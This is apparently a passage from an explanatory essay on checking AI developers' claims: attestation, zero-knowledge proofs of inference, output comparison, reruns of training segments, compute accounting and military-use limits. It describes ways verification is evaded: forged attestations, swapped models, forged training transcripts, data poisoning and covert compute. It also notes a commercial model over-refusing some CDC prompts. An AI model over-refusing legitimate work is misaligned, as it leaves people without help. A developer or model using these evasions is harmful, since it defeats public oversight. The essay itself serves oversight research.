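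The list has to be public for this to reassure a doubter. A company with a private list could show one version to an auditor and another to a customer. A public log lets the company add entries, but anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint of the log would notice if the company removed or altered one. A company can still log dishonest software, but the entry would be public, and researchers may find and study it.

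Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, works this way. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in Apple's public log can read it. Apple promised to publish the software images within 90 days of logging them, gave researchers tools to run the software on their own Macs, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

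The device makes the comparison automatically, which is an advantage because hardly anyone would do it by hand. But Apple makes the phone, the server chip and the server software, and it keeps the log. The comparison therefore helps someone who thinks Apple is lying only if researchers they trust watch the log and inspect the software. Apple built the system to support a promise about privacy, so it offers little evidence about the model's goals.

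A company can use the same technology without letting the public check its claims. A server in Google's Private AI Compute service receives its credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values", according to Google's technical brief, which noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes. This may keep an intruder's server out of Google's system, but outsiders can't make the same comparison because only Google holds those values.

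Attestation also depends on the signing key staying secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a false statement that a machine is running approved software, and the user's check will pass. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines using physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. They also showed that forged attestations could undermine Nvidia's protections for AI workloads. A few weeks earlier, largely the same academic researchers had published WireTap, and a separate group had published Battering RAM, both physical attacks on older server hardware.

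Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks. That is reasonable when the customer is a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, which has guards and little reason to attack its customers. It is much less reassuring when the suspect is the AI developer, because the developer or its business partner controls the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state, but TEE.fail's equipment cost less than many laptops.

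A valid signature still makes it much less likely that a remote hacker or a lazy operator swapped the model, or that someone swapped it by accident. Forging a signature requires someone to tamper with the hardware and keep quiet about it, so inspectors, seals and cameras would make attestation more convincing. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical inspection of data centers can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The TEE.fail team did not test Apple's chips, so its results don't show whether Private Cloud Compute is secure.

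### Zero-knowledge proofs

A mathematical proof can remove the chip maker from the list of people to trust. The developer (the prover) shows the user (the verifier) that it carried out a computation correctly, while keeping some of the inputs secret. *JSTprove* (2025) gives the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover can always convince the verifier.
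- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the secret inputs.

For an AI developer, the secret inputs are the weights. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT. The prototype works in three stages.

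The developer first processes each model's weights once and publishes a commitment to them. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this step takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5 MB file, which each user downloads once.

After the model answers a question, a graphics chip (GPU) produces a proof. Running a language model is a very long series of arithmetic steps, which the proof system treats as equations that must all hold. It encodes the steps so that one wrong step would spoil a large share of the encoded values. Checking a small random sample therefore catches a false calculation almost every time. A hash of the proof's earlier parts determines which values to sample, so the developer can't pick convenient ones.

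Finally, the user's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer. It needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) defines the check as passing exactly when some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the declared type of model produce the given output from the given input. This doesn't show that the developer made the commitment from the weights the auditor tested, so an auditor still has to confirm that separately. Otherwise the developer could commit to the wrong model from the start and still pass every check.

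Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", meaning it uses only some of its weights (about 17 billion) for each token (a fragment of text). The prover skips the rest, which saves a lot of work.

| FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one Nvidia H100 GPU | About 110 tokens a second |
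| GPU time, compared with simply running the model | 70 to 95 times as much |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the one previous system to prove Maverick's output needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At full speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for that many. Users would wait longer than that, because FlashProve reaches full speed by proving requests together. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes. FlashProve handles a single request at about 17 tokens a second, so a full-length one takes about a minute.

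*Sable* (2026) describes a rival system whose proofs do not hide the weights, so it suits open models. The paper calculates that such proofs would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, which a popular service would reach quickly. By comparison, one FlashProve commitment covers about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, checks the sampled parts of the weights inside the proof, so they never appear in public and repeated use doesn't erode their secrecy. This design needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or around 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

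Users could demand proofs for a random selection of past answers, because FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered. No company will multiply its computing bill by 70 to prove every answer, but proving one in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to the GPU time. If a developer secretly used a different model for 1% of answers, demanding proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of catching it. One person could download those 300 proofs (about 5.6 GB) and check them on an ordinary computer in under two hours. Users would have to treat a refusal to supply a proof as a failed check, or a dishonest developer would claim that the proofs for the other model's answers were lost.

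FlashProve is still far from ready for this. Its limit of 1,024 tokens is about 750 words of English, which is too short for many conversations and far too short for an agent that works all day. Blanco adds that it handles only mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic tested it on a public model rather than on Claude and describes the work as "intermediate progress".

Hidden instructions are another difficulty. The proof connects an answer to the model's entire input, which in a commercial product includes text that the developer adds. To let users check the proof, the developer would also have to publish that text or commit to it. Developers may dislike this, but it would help the public. If a developer published its instructions and later secretly added a line promoting its own products, the proof would no longer match the published instructions.

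Users also have to trust the software that checks the proof. Google had used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had an efficient design for a code-breaking quantum computer without revealing the design. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (April 2026) that it had exploited flaws in Google's code to produce a "proof" of an even better design. Until Google fixed the flaws, its system could certify results that nobody had achieved, though Google's own scientific claims still stood.

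Claude helped write FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, Anthropic wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Pogorelec explains that the release includes a fast verifier for everyday use and a slow reference verifier in Lean, and that the two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

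Because the verifier's code is public, even one of Anthropic's harshest critics could check the proof, or write a new verifier from the published specification. Zero-knowledge proofs appeal to a suspicious public mainly because people who distrust the developer can choose a checker who has no ties to it and doesn't need its permission.

### Cheaper checks by recomputing parts of the work

Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee to make proving much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to a record of the model's intermediate calculations. The verifier then asks to see randomly chosen parts of the record and checks that they fit together. This avoids the minutes it can take to generate a full proof, but a random sample may miss a small alteration.

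*TensorCommitments* (2026) uses a verifier that holds a copy of the weights and recomputes selected values. The provider's extra work for Mixtral, a model with 47 billion weights, took about a tenth of a second. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports a method that was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge system in its comparison on a model with 7 billion weights, though the two don't provide identical guarantees.

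These methods suit an auditor better than the public, because an auditor may have a copy of the weights and can judge whether the weaker guarantee is enough for the claim being checked.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A tester can also check a service without the provider's cooperation by sending the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers.

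Checking for identical outputs doesn't work, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Outputs can differ even with the randomness switched off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model was asked the same question 1,000 times, on a setting that always picks the most likely next token, and gave 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes how the arithmetic is rounded. A single mismatch is therefore not evidence that the model was swapped.

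Testers can compare many answers from a service with many from a reference copy of the model, and check whether both sets plausibly came from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). Their method had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, with an average of ten answers per question and a false alarm rate of 5%. A test with 25 questions would therefore need 250 short answers, which would cost less than a dollar from most services. When they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The test can't distinguish fraud from a faulty setting or from compression of the weights to save money.

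The test becomes far more sensitive when the tester knows the random numbers the service uses to pick tokens, as in *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). An honest service should then pick almost exactly the same tokens as the reference copy. Given one sample of about 300 tokens from the original model and one from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, the paper's scoring method identified which was which more than 99.9% of the time. The service does no extra work, but the tester needs a copy of the model and the hardware to run it.

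Most people can't meet that requirement when the weights are secret, but they can still compare the model with its past behavior. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests one token at a time and looks at the probabilities the model assigned to it. The test could detect a single step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many developers don't disclose these probabilities.

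An auditor could record several thousand of the model's answers during the audit and publish some of them with their questions, so that anyone could check whether the public service still answers similarly. The auditor should keep the remaining questions secret, because a dishonest developer could recognize the published questions and send them to the audited model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) reports that tests using only text have trouble detecting compressed models, and that a provider is harder to catch when it swaps the model for only some requests.

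A distrustful public would also have to deal with false alarms. If 1,000 volunteers each run a test with a 5% false alarm rate on an honest service, about 50 will wrongly conclude that the model was swapped, and some will post that result. Requiring the same result three times in a row, with new questions each time, reduces the false alarm rate to about one in 8,000.

### Tang's proposal for replaying safety tests

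Readers of a developer's safety test results can't confirm that the developer tested the same model it sells, or that it published the complete record. Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister and helped set up its AI Evaluation Center in 2023, proposes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) to let the public replay those tests.

The idea has a precedent in operating systems. Even when their code belongs to a company, Tang writes, the norm is now for each component to have a hash, so that anyone can tell whether two copies contain the same software. Tang's proposal would bring something similar to AI in three steps:

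1. The developer includes a hash in the name of each version of a model, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. The developer runs its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, which records the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs, and signs the record.
3. The developer places the exact model in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for releasing it. The condition might be that public models already exceed it on every risk that the developer tracks, so that release would add little danger. Anyone could then rerun the tests and compare the transcripts.

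Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The first step is difficult because answers vary so much, but it is feasible. Thinking Machines Lab modified the software that runs a model and got the same answer all 1,000 times, though the model ran more slowly.

The delayed release is the most original part. A developer that faked its results would know roughly when outsiders could discover the fraud, and it couldn't withdraw the evidence. Ordinary citizens wouldn't have to trust a chip's signature forever, because a university or a hostile newspaper could eventually rerun the tests on its own machines.

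A complete record of one run doesn't show how many runs there were. A developer could test privately 20 times, fix only what the tests measure, and record only the final attempt. Publishing the test plan beforehand and logging every run would make this harder, but the developer could still practice on a machine outside the scheme. The escrow also needs a keeper who will release the model even if the developer objects or has gone bankrupt. If the release condition depends on "all tracked risks", whoever tracks the risks can delay the release, so an outside body should probably decide when the condition is met.

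### Who can run each check

| Method | Who can run it | Whom they must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with a public log | Anyone whose device checks automatically | The chip maker, everyone with physical access to the servers, the log keeper, and whoever inspects the logged software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone with an ordinary computer, once the developer supplies proofs | The author of the verifier, and the auditor who matched the commitment to the tested weights |
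| Output comparison, public weights | Anyone who can run or rent a copy | Whoever runs the reference copy |
| Output comparison, secret weights | An auditor with a copy; the public can only compare with past answers | The auditor, or whoever recorded the past answers |
| Tang's replay | Anyone can check signatures at first; anyone with enough hardware can rerun the tests after release | The chip maker until the release, and the escrow keeper |

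Most people will never read a verifier's source code, so they have to rely on someone who has, and it matters who chooses that person. A skeptic reading METR's reports has to accept an evaluator that Anthropic let in, but if a proof or log is public, the skeptic can wait for an expert on their own side to check it. Several rival experts can also check the same proof. This lowers the skeptic's estimate of the chance that the company has captured the checker, which a better test inside the company does not do.

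For now, output comparison is the only one of these checks that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation, and it works best on open models. The others require the developer to supply signatures or proofs.

### The right model can still have the wrong goals

Suppose a developer trains a model with a secret loyalty to one of its investors. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Every proof passes, because the disloyal model did produce every answer.

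Proof of which model is running cannot reveal whether the developer lied about its training goals, so no number of valid proofs should change what anyone believes about those goals. A company that advertised its model as "cryptographically verified" could easily give customers the impression that its goals had been verified too.

Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about governments checking each other's models. They write that even if engineers solve the problems of security and identity, many important properties may remain impossible to verify because the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

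However, proof of identity makes other evidence more useful. If an auditor finds no sign of favoritism in a model, a proof lets customers confirm that the finding applies to the model they are using. If volunteers find that a model favors its maker, the developer can't reply that they were using another version. Investigators of a dishonest developer could accumulate evidence about one fixed set of weights and keep studying those weights as their tools improve. To learn how the developer produced the weights, they would need evidence from the training.

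## Proving how a model was trained

If a developer trained a model toward an undisclosed goal, the best evidence is in the training run. A verifier could repeat the whole run and check whether it produces the same model, but this would cost about as much as the original training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by repeating only a small part of it.

### Rerunning randomly chosen segments

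Training consists of a very large number of small steps. At each step, the computer measures how badly the model does on a batch of data and adjusts the weights slightly. Anyone who has the code, the weights from one point in training and the next few batches can repeat those steps without repeating the earlier ones.

A developer could make a run checkable as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other numbers that the training method keeps. It also records which data it used between checkpoints.
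2. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the checkpoints, the data and the code.
3. Someone then draws segments of the run at random.
4. For each segment, a verifier loads the first checkpoint, reruns the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The segments to be checked have to be drawn after the developer makes its commitment, because a developer that knew them in advance could compute only those honestly. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, therefore draws them using a public value that doesn't yet exist when the scientist makes the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. A televised lottery would also work.

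A rerun may not produce exactly the same weights, because of the small rounding differences that also make a model's answers vary. The SciCheck verifier compares the mismatch with the distance the weights moved during the segment, but tolerating any mismatch leaves a developer some room to cheat.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who owned a model, since a thief would have the final weights but not the checkpoints. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit adapted it for regulating AI. Under his proposal, chips would log snapshots of a model's weights during large training runs, so nobody would have to trust the developer to keep the log. The developer would later have to supply a training transcript (the settings, data and checkpoints) for each snapshot.

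Developers won't willingly share a training transcript, because it contains almost everything a competitor would want. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the reruns on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. This protects the developer's secrets, but the public would learn little more than whether the run passed.

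### Forged transcripts

A successful rerun shows that one checkpoint leads to the next, but not that the developer produced the model that way. A forger could, for example, join the start of one run to the end of another, leaving a single false segment that a random check would probably miss.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defenses. First, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so it can't choose either to suit a forgery. Second, the verifier tests each checkpoint on the data that came immediately before it. Models briefly memorize recent training data, so if the transcript is genuine, the checkpoint should do unusually well. These checks caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research.

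These checks were much weaker against a developer that used all the declared data and quietly added more, which is probably what a developer with a hidden goal would do. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that the memory check could not reliably detect added data. Their system records every training step, with a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after. The fingerprint at the end of each step must match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard to slip in extra training between steps. The system also replays a random 1% of steps during the run. In tests, it caught nearly all additions large enough to poison a model, and it slowed training by at most 19% on a model with 2 billion weights.

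However, the system relies on a deliberately obscured program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. A doubter could object, as with attestation, that the developer under suspicion controls the building that houses the machines.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this assumption. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls training substantially harder to prove than a model's answers. Training takes much longer, often involves randomness, and needs far more computation. Liu and Sharma note that one earlier system needed up to a second per step for a model with only 10 million weights. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue that such proofs are possible for the largest models.

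Baker and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, a developer can't fix the order of the data in advance if the model generates it during training. They suggest checking how the developer generated the data instead, but this is less well tested. Developers shape much of a model's behavior through reinforcement learning, so the method is weakest at the stage that someone worried about hidden goals would most want to check.

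### How many segments to rerun

Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier reruns *s* of them, chosen at random. Each rerun misses the false segments with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

| Share of segments that are false | 100 reruns | 300 reruns | 3,000 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
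| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The size of the run doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 reruns check an enormous run about as well as a small one. But the computation required does depend on size. If the hypothetical run of 100,000 chips for 90 days from the discussion of audits were divided into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each, rerunning 300 segments would use 3% of the original computation, equivalent to running 3,000 chips for 90 days.

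Shorter segments take less compute to rerun but require more checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint might take 12 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill 120 petabytes. The developer can save space by letting the verifier draw segments during the run. In *SciCheck*, the scientist commits to the checkpoints after each pass through the data, keeps the ones drawn for checking, and deletes the rest.

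Random reruns work well against a developer that faked much of its run, perhaps to save money, but badly against one that cheated briefly. A brief cheat can be enough to change a model's goals. In the Anthropic experiments described earlier, about 10,000 examples of good behavior cut a model's misbehavior on a test by roughly a third. If each example were 1,000 tokens long, the set would be a millionth of a training set of ten trillion tokens. Liu and Sharma also cite research that found poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples, however large the training set. The share of training that a cheater needs to hide therefore shrinks as models grow.

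To have a 95% chance of catching a single false segment out of 10,000, a verifier has to rerun 95% of the segments. It would be better to concentrate on the later stages of training, which do most to shape a model's conduct and may use far less computation than pretraining. If one of these stages took 1% of the total computation, rerunning all of it would take a third as much computation as rerunning the 300 random segments above. The verifier would still have to sample the pretraining, and someone would have to read the data, because rerunning the training doesn't detect a harmful example that the developer openly recorded.

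### Chips that record their own work

Chips could also record much more than snapshots of the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops David Dalrymple's idea for doing this. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign statements.

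The second processor would issue signed receipts for the chip's work, and other processors could combine receipts from several chips. If three chips helped train a model, for example, the combined receipt could show only the total number of operations they contributed, or only that the total was below a legal limit. Receipts could also include hashes of the training data, so that a developer could later prove to an auditor which data it used.

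People would have to trust the devices. The proposed design is open so that rival states could inspect it, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. The arithmetic is the same as for reruns. If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and someone has tampered with 1,000 of them, they have a 63% chance of testing at least one bad device. If someone has tampered with only a handful, the inspectors would probably test none of the bad ones.

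Petrie and colleagues expect the necessary security to take several years to develop. They say the receipts could show how much computation and which data went into a model, and perhaps whether the developer used reinforcement learning. It may also be possible to verify that a developer trained a model in a particular way to follow a constitution or model specification, but they call the practical details "still an open problem", partly because models may not have precisely defined goals.

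### Would a record of training on a constitution show intention?

If the engineering problems were solved, a verifier could confirm that a developer had trained its model on its published constitution. That confirmation would be better evidence of the developer's intention than the model's behavior, which depends partly on luck. It would also be better evidence than a memo, which staff can write for show, because the training run produced the model that the company sells.

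But the constitution might have played only a small part in training. A developer could train on the document in one stage and reward answers that sell its products in another. The verifier therefore has to know what the developer rewarded, which a list of training documents wouldn't show.

The grading would probably be the most useful part of the transcript. A verifier could take pairs of answers that differ only in the name of the company they recommend, run them through the developer's grading system, and see which scored higher. Unlike volunteers who test the finished model, the verifier could tell whether a bias came from the grading. Human grading is harder to rerun, but the verifier could still read the graders' instructions and compare the scores they gave.

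The public might be able to learn something from the training data without seeing it. The survey of cryptographic methods describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data and receive answers with proofs. For example, they might ask how many of the highest-scoring answers praised the developer. Each question has to be precise enough for a computer to answer, so "Did you train it to be manipulative?" would not work.

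A transcript also wouldn't show what the developer expected the training to achieve. A cynical company might train on a constitution it knew to be ineffective, just so it could truthfully say it had trained on one. A record of several training rounds would be more informative than a record of one. If the developer measured the model's departures from the constitution and changed its training to reduce them, it was probably trying to make the model comply.

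Even with these gaps, a complete transcript could improve detection of hidden training goals more than any test of the finished model. Millions of test questions can miss a rare trigger, but a developer that deliberately trained it in had to use some data, reward or code to do so. It is hard to make sure that the transcript is complete.

### Showing that nothing else was trained

For a single model, a developer can largely prove that it has declared all of its training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes an obvious way to cheat, in which the developer first trains on its private data and then begins the declared run from the resulting weights. Starting the run from verifiably random weights rules this out. Extra training after the declared run would change the weights, so the model on sale would no longer match the last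 checkpoint.

A second, undeclared model is harder to rule out. A developer could secretly train a model to favor one of its investors, then use that model to write examples or score answers for the declared run. Every segment of that run would still rerun correctly. To catch this, the verifier would need to know where the examples and scores came from and have a transcript for each model that helped produce them.

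A pledge to slow down or to train nothing above a certain size is harder still to check, because it covers everything the company does. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts. The verifier must confirm that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the known data centers did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centers. A company that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so a very good check of declared training is worth little if nobody looks for undeclared training.

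They describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four parts by itself.

| Layer | What it involves | Readiness in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Some features exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
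| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use and other signals, alongside reruns of declared work | Existing methods are incomplete, and sensors would have to be built and installed |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Ready to set up, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple and familiar, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another's projects | Already exists, but other parties can't easily check the findings |

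The layer that uses physical sensors relies on compute accounting, which works somewhat like a financial audit. The verifier estimates how much computation the chips performed and checks that declared work accounts for nearly all of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simple version for cloud companies, based on their usage logs and billing records:

Computation = peak speed of a chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

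Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% utilization, perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the developer declared 40% but reached 50%, it could hide a fifth of its work. A customer could also split its work across several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share their records.

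Chip utilization is hard to check from outside. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If a verifier assumes that a developer used its chips as efficiently as anyone could, an honest developer with inefficient software would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help.

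Electricity meters are appealing because they don't depend on the developer's chips or software. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. A meter is also a poor guide to the amount of computation, because the energy needed for each operation varies widely.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out, based on measurements of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. In the worst case, that amount was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed on the declared kind of work, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic. It fell to 5.9% with several extra restrictions and a verifier able to rerun the declared work. These are upper bounds,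 so a real cheater might manage less, but they are a good reason not to rely on a meter alone. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has since tested electrical measurements on a newer chip, the H200, including cases where training was hidden inside the declared work of answering users.

Another approach is to record everything that enters or leaves a data center. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic, and the developer must later show that its declared work matches the record. This avoids estimating utilization, but it doesn't help find undeclared data centers. To find those, Aarne and Petrie propose a registry that tracks chips from the factory onward. Chips sold before the registry existed would be a problem, because someone could have stockpiled them.

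### Checking a pledge to slow down

The slowdown Amodei proposed would depend on checks like these. A limit on very large training runs is the easiest version to check. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Cheating at that scale requires hiding a great deal of hardware and electricity, and usually hundreds of people. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, for instance, listed 529 contributors.

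Their proposals don't cover smaller training runs. In their example, a verifier might be able to confirm that 90% of a model's training data followed a rule, but not necessarily that all of it did. The checks could therefore support a pledge not to train a much larger model, but do little for someone who suspects a hidden goal, because training a model to have one might take only a few chips for a few days.

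If the 5.9% bound applied to a site with 100,000 chips, a meter could miss work equivalent to 5,900 chips running constantly, enough to count as large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition. Verifiers would need other evidence, such as network records or inspectors' interviews with staff about what a particular job was for.

An imperfect check can still make a slowdown stable. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model of two states deciding whether to break an agreement. Each state does better by keeping the agreement if the other would notice cheating quickly enough to hold the cheater's chance of winning the race to 75% or less. This assumes that both states see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race and value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A company whose investors expect enormous profits from winning might value winning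 much more highly.

Parts of such a system already exist. Liu and Sharma have released their software and a public leaderboard for certified training runs. They say their system is the first of its kind to be practical for a language model with over a billion weights, but the largest model they tried is about 1/200 the size of Llama 4 Maverick, which was used to test FlashProve. The engineering firm Amodo Design has set up chips with electrical sensors for researchers to experiment on. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined using security features in existing hardware, though the tests examined a model's behavior and not its training.

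A limit on computation could also fail to slow progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a company might stay within a compute limit and still improve its models quickly by finding better methods. Verifiers using compute accounting would correctly conclude that the company had kept its promise. A pledge about the pace of progress would have to cover capabilities too, and verifiers would need to test the company's unreleased models.

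## Checking limits on how models are used

A developer can train a model exactly as it said it would and still let people use it in ways it claims to forbid. Most deployment limits apply to customers, so the developer has to enforce these limits, and outsiders have to judge whether it does. When a developer says it is withholding a model, it has to enforce that limit on itself.

### How a limit takes effect

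Developers can put a limit into effect in several ways, and they usually combine them.

| Method | How it works | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Customers accept a published list of forbidden uses | The text, but not whether anyone obeys it |
| Contract clause | One customer negotiates its own terms, which may replace the public ones | Whatever the parties choose to publish |
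| Trained refusals | Training makes the model decline certain requests | How the public model responds, but not a customer's special version |
| Filters | Separate software, often a small model called a classifier, scans requests and answers and blocks some | That something blocked a request, though often not whether it was the filter or the model |
| Account monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse across a customer's conversations | Almost nothing beyond the developer's own reports |
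| Cut-off | The developer suspends an account or ends a contract | Usually nothing, unless the customer or the developer announces it |

A refusal or a filter can stop a use that a policy or a contract only forbids. For some customers, the only limits are policies or contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the example of Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security agencies. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguard gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic's ban on certain military uses was therefore "a purely contractual limit".

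Someone who asks the public Claude to help monitor protesters and is refused learns little about what Claude Gov would do. But there can be good reasons for a special version. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

### The dispute over military use

In 2026 a dispute between AI companies and the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) showed how little outsiders can learn about limits on how AI models are used. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which no person makes the decision to attack.

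In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, defended these by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

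The two sides also described the limits differently. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions and that its two limits concerned broad areas of use.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Events then moved quickly:

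- **February 26:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **February 27:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply the military's classified networks.
- **February 28:** OpenAI published excerpts from its contract.
- **March 2:** OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance.
- **March 4:** Anthropic received formal notice of the designation. On the same day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".
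- **March 9:** Anthropic sued in two federal courts.

Anthropic knew the likely consequences when it refused. It later told the court in California that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. A company that didn't care about the two limits would probably have signed, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant them, even though refusing also brought it favorable publicity.

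This is not evidence that the military had been obeying Anthropic's terms. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude to identify targets in Iran even after Hegseth's ban. That use may not have broken the terms, because a person may have approved each target. But when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

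### What "lawful" left open

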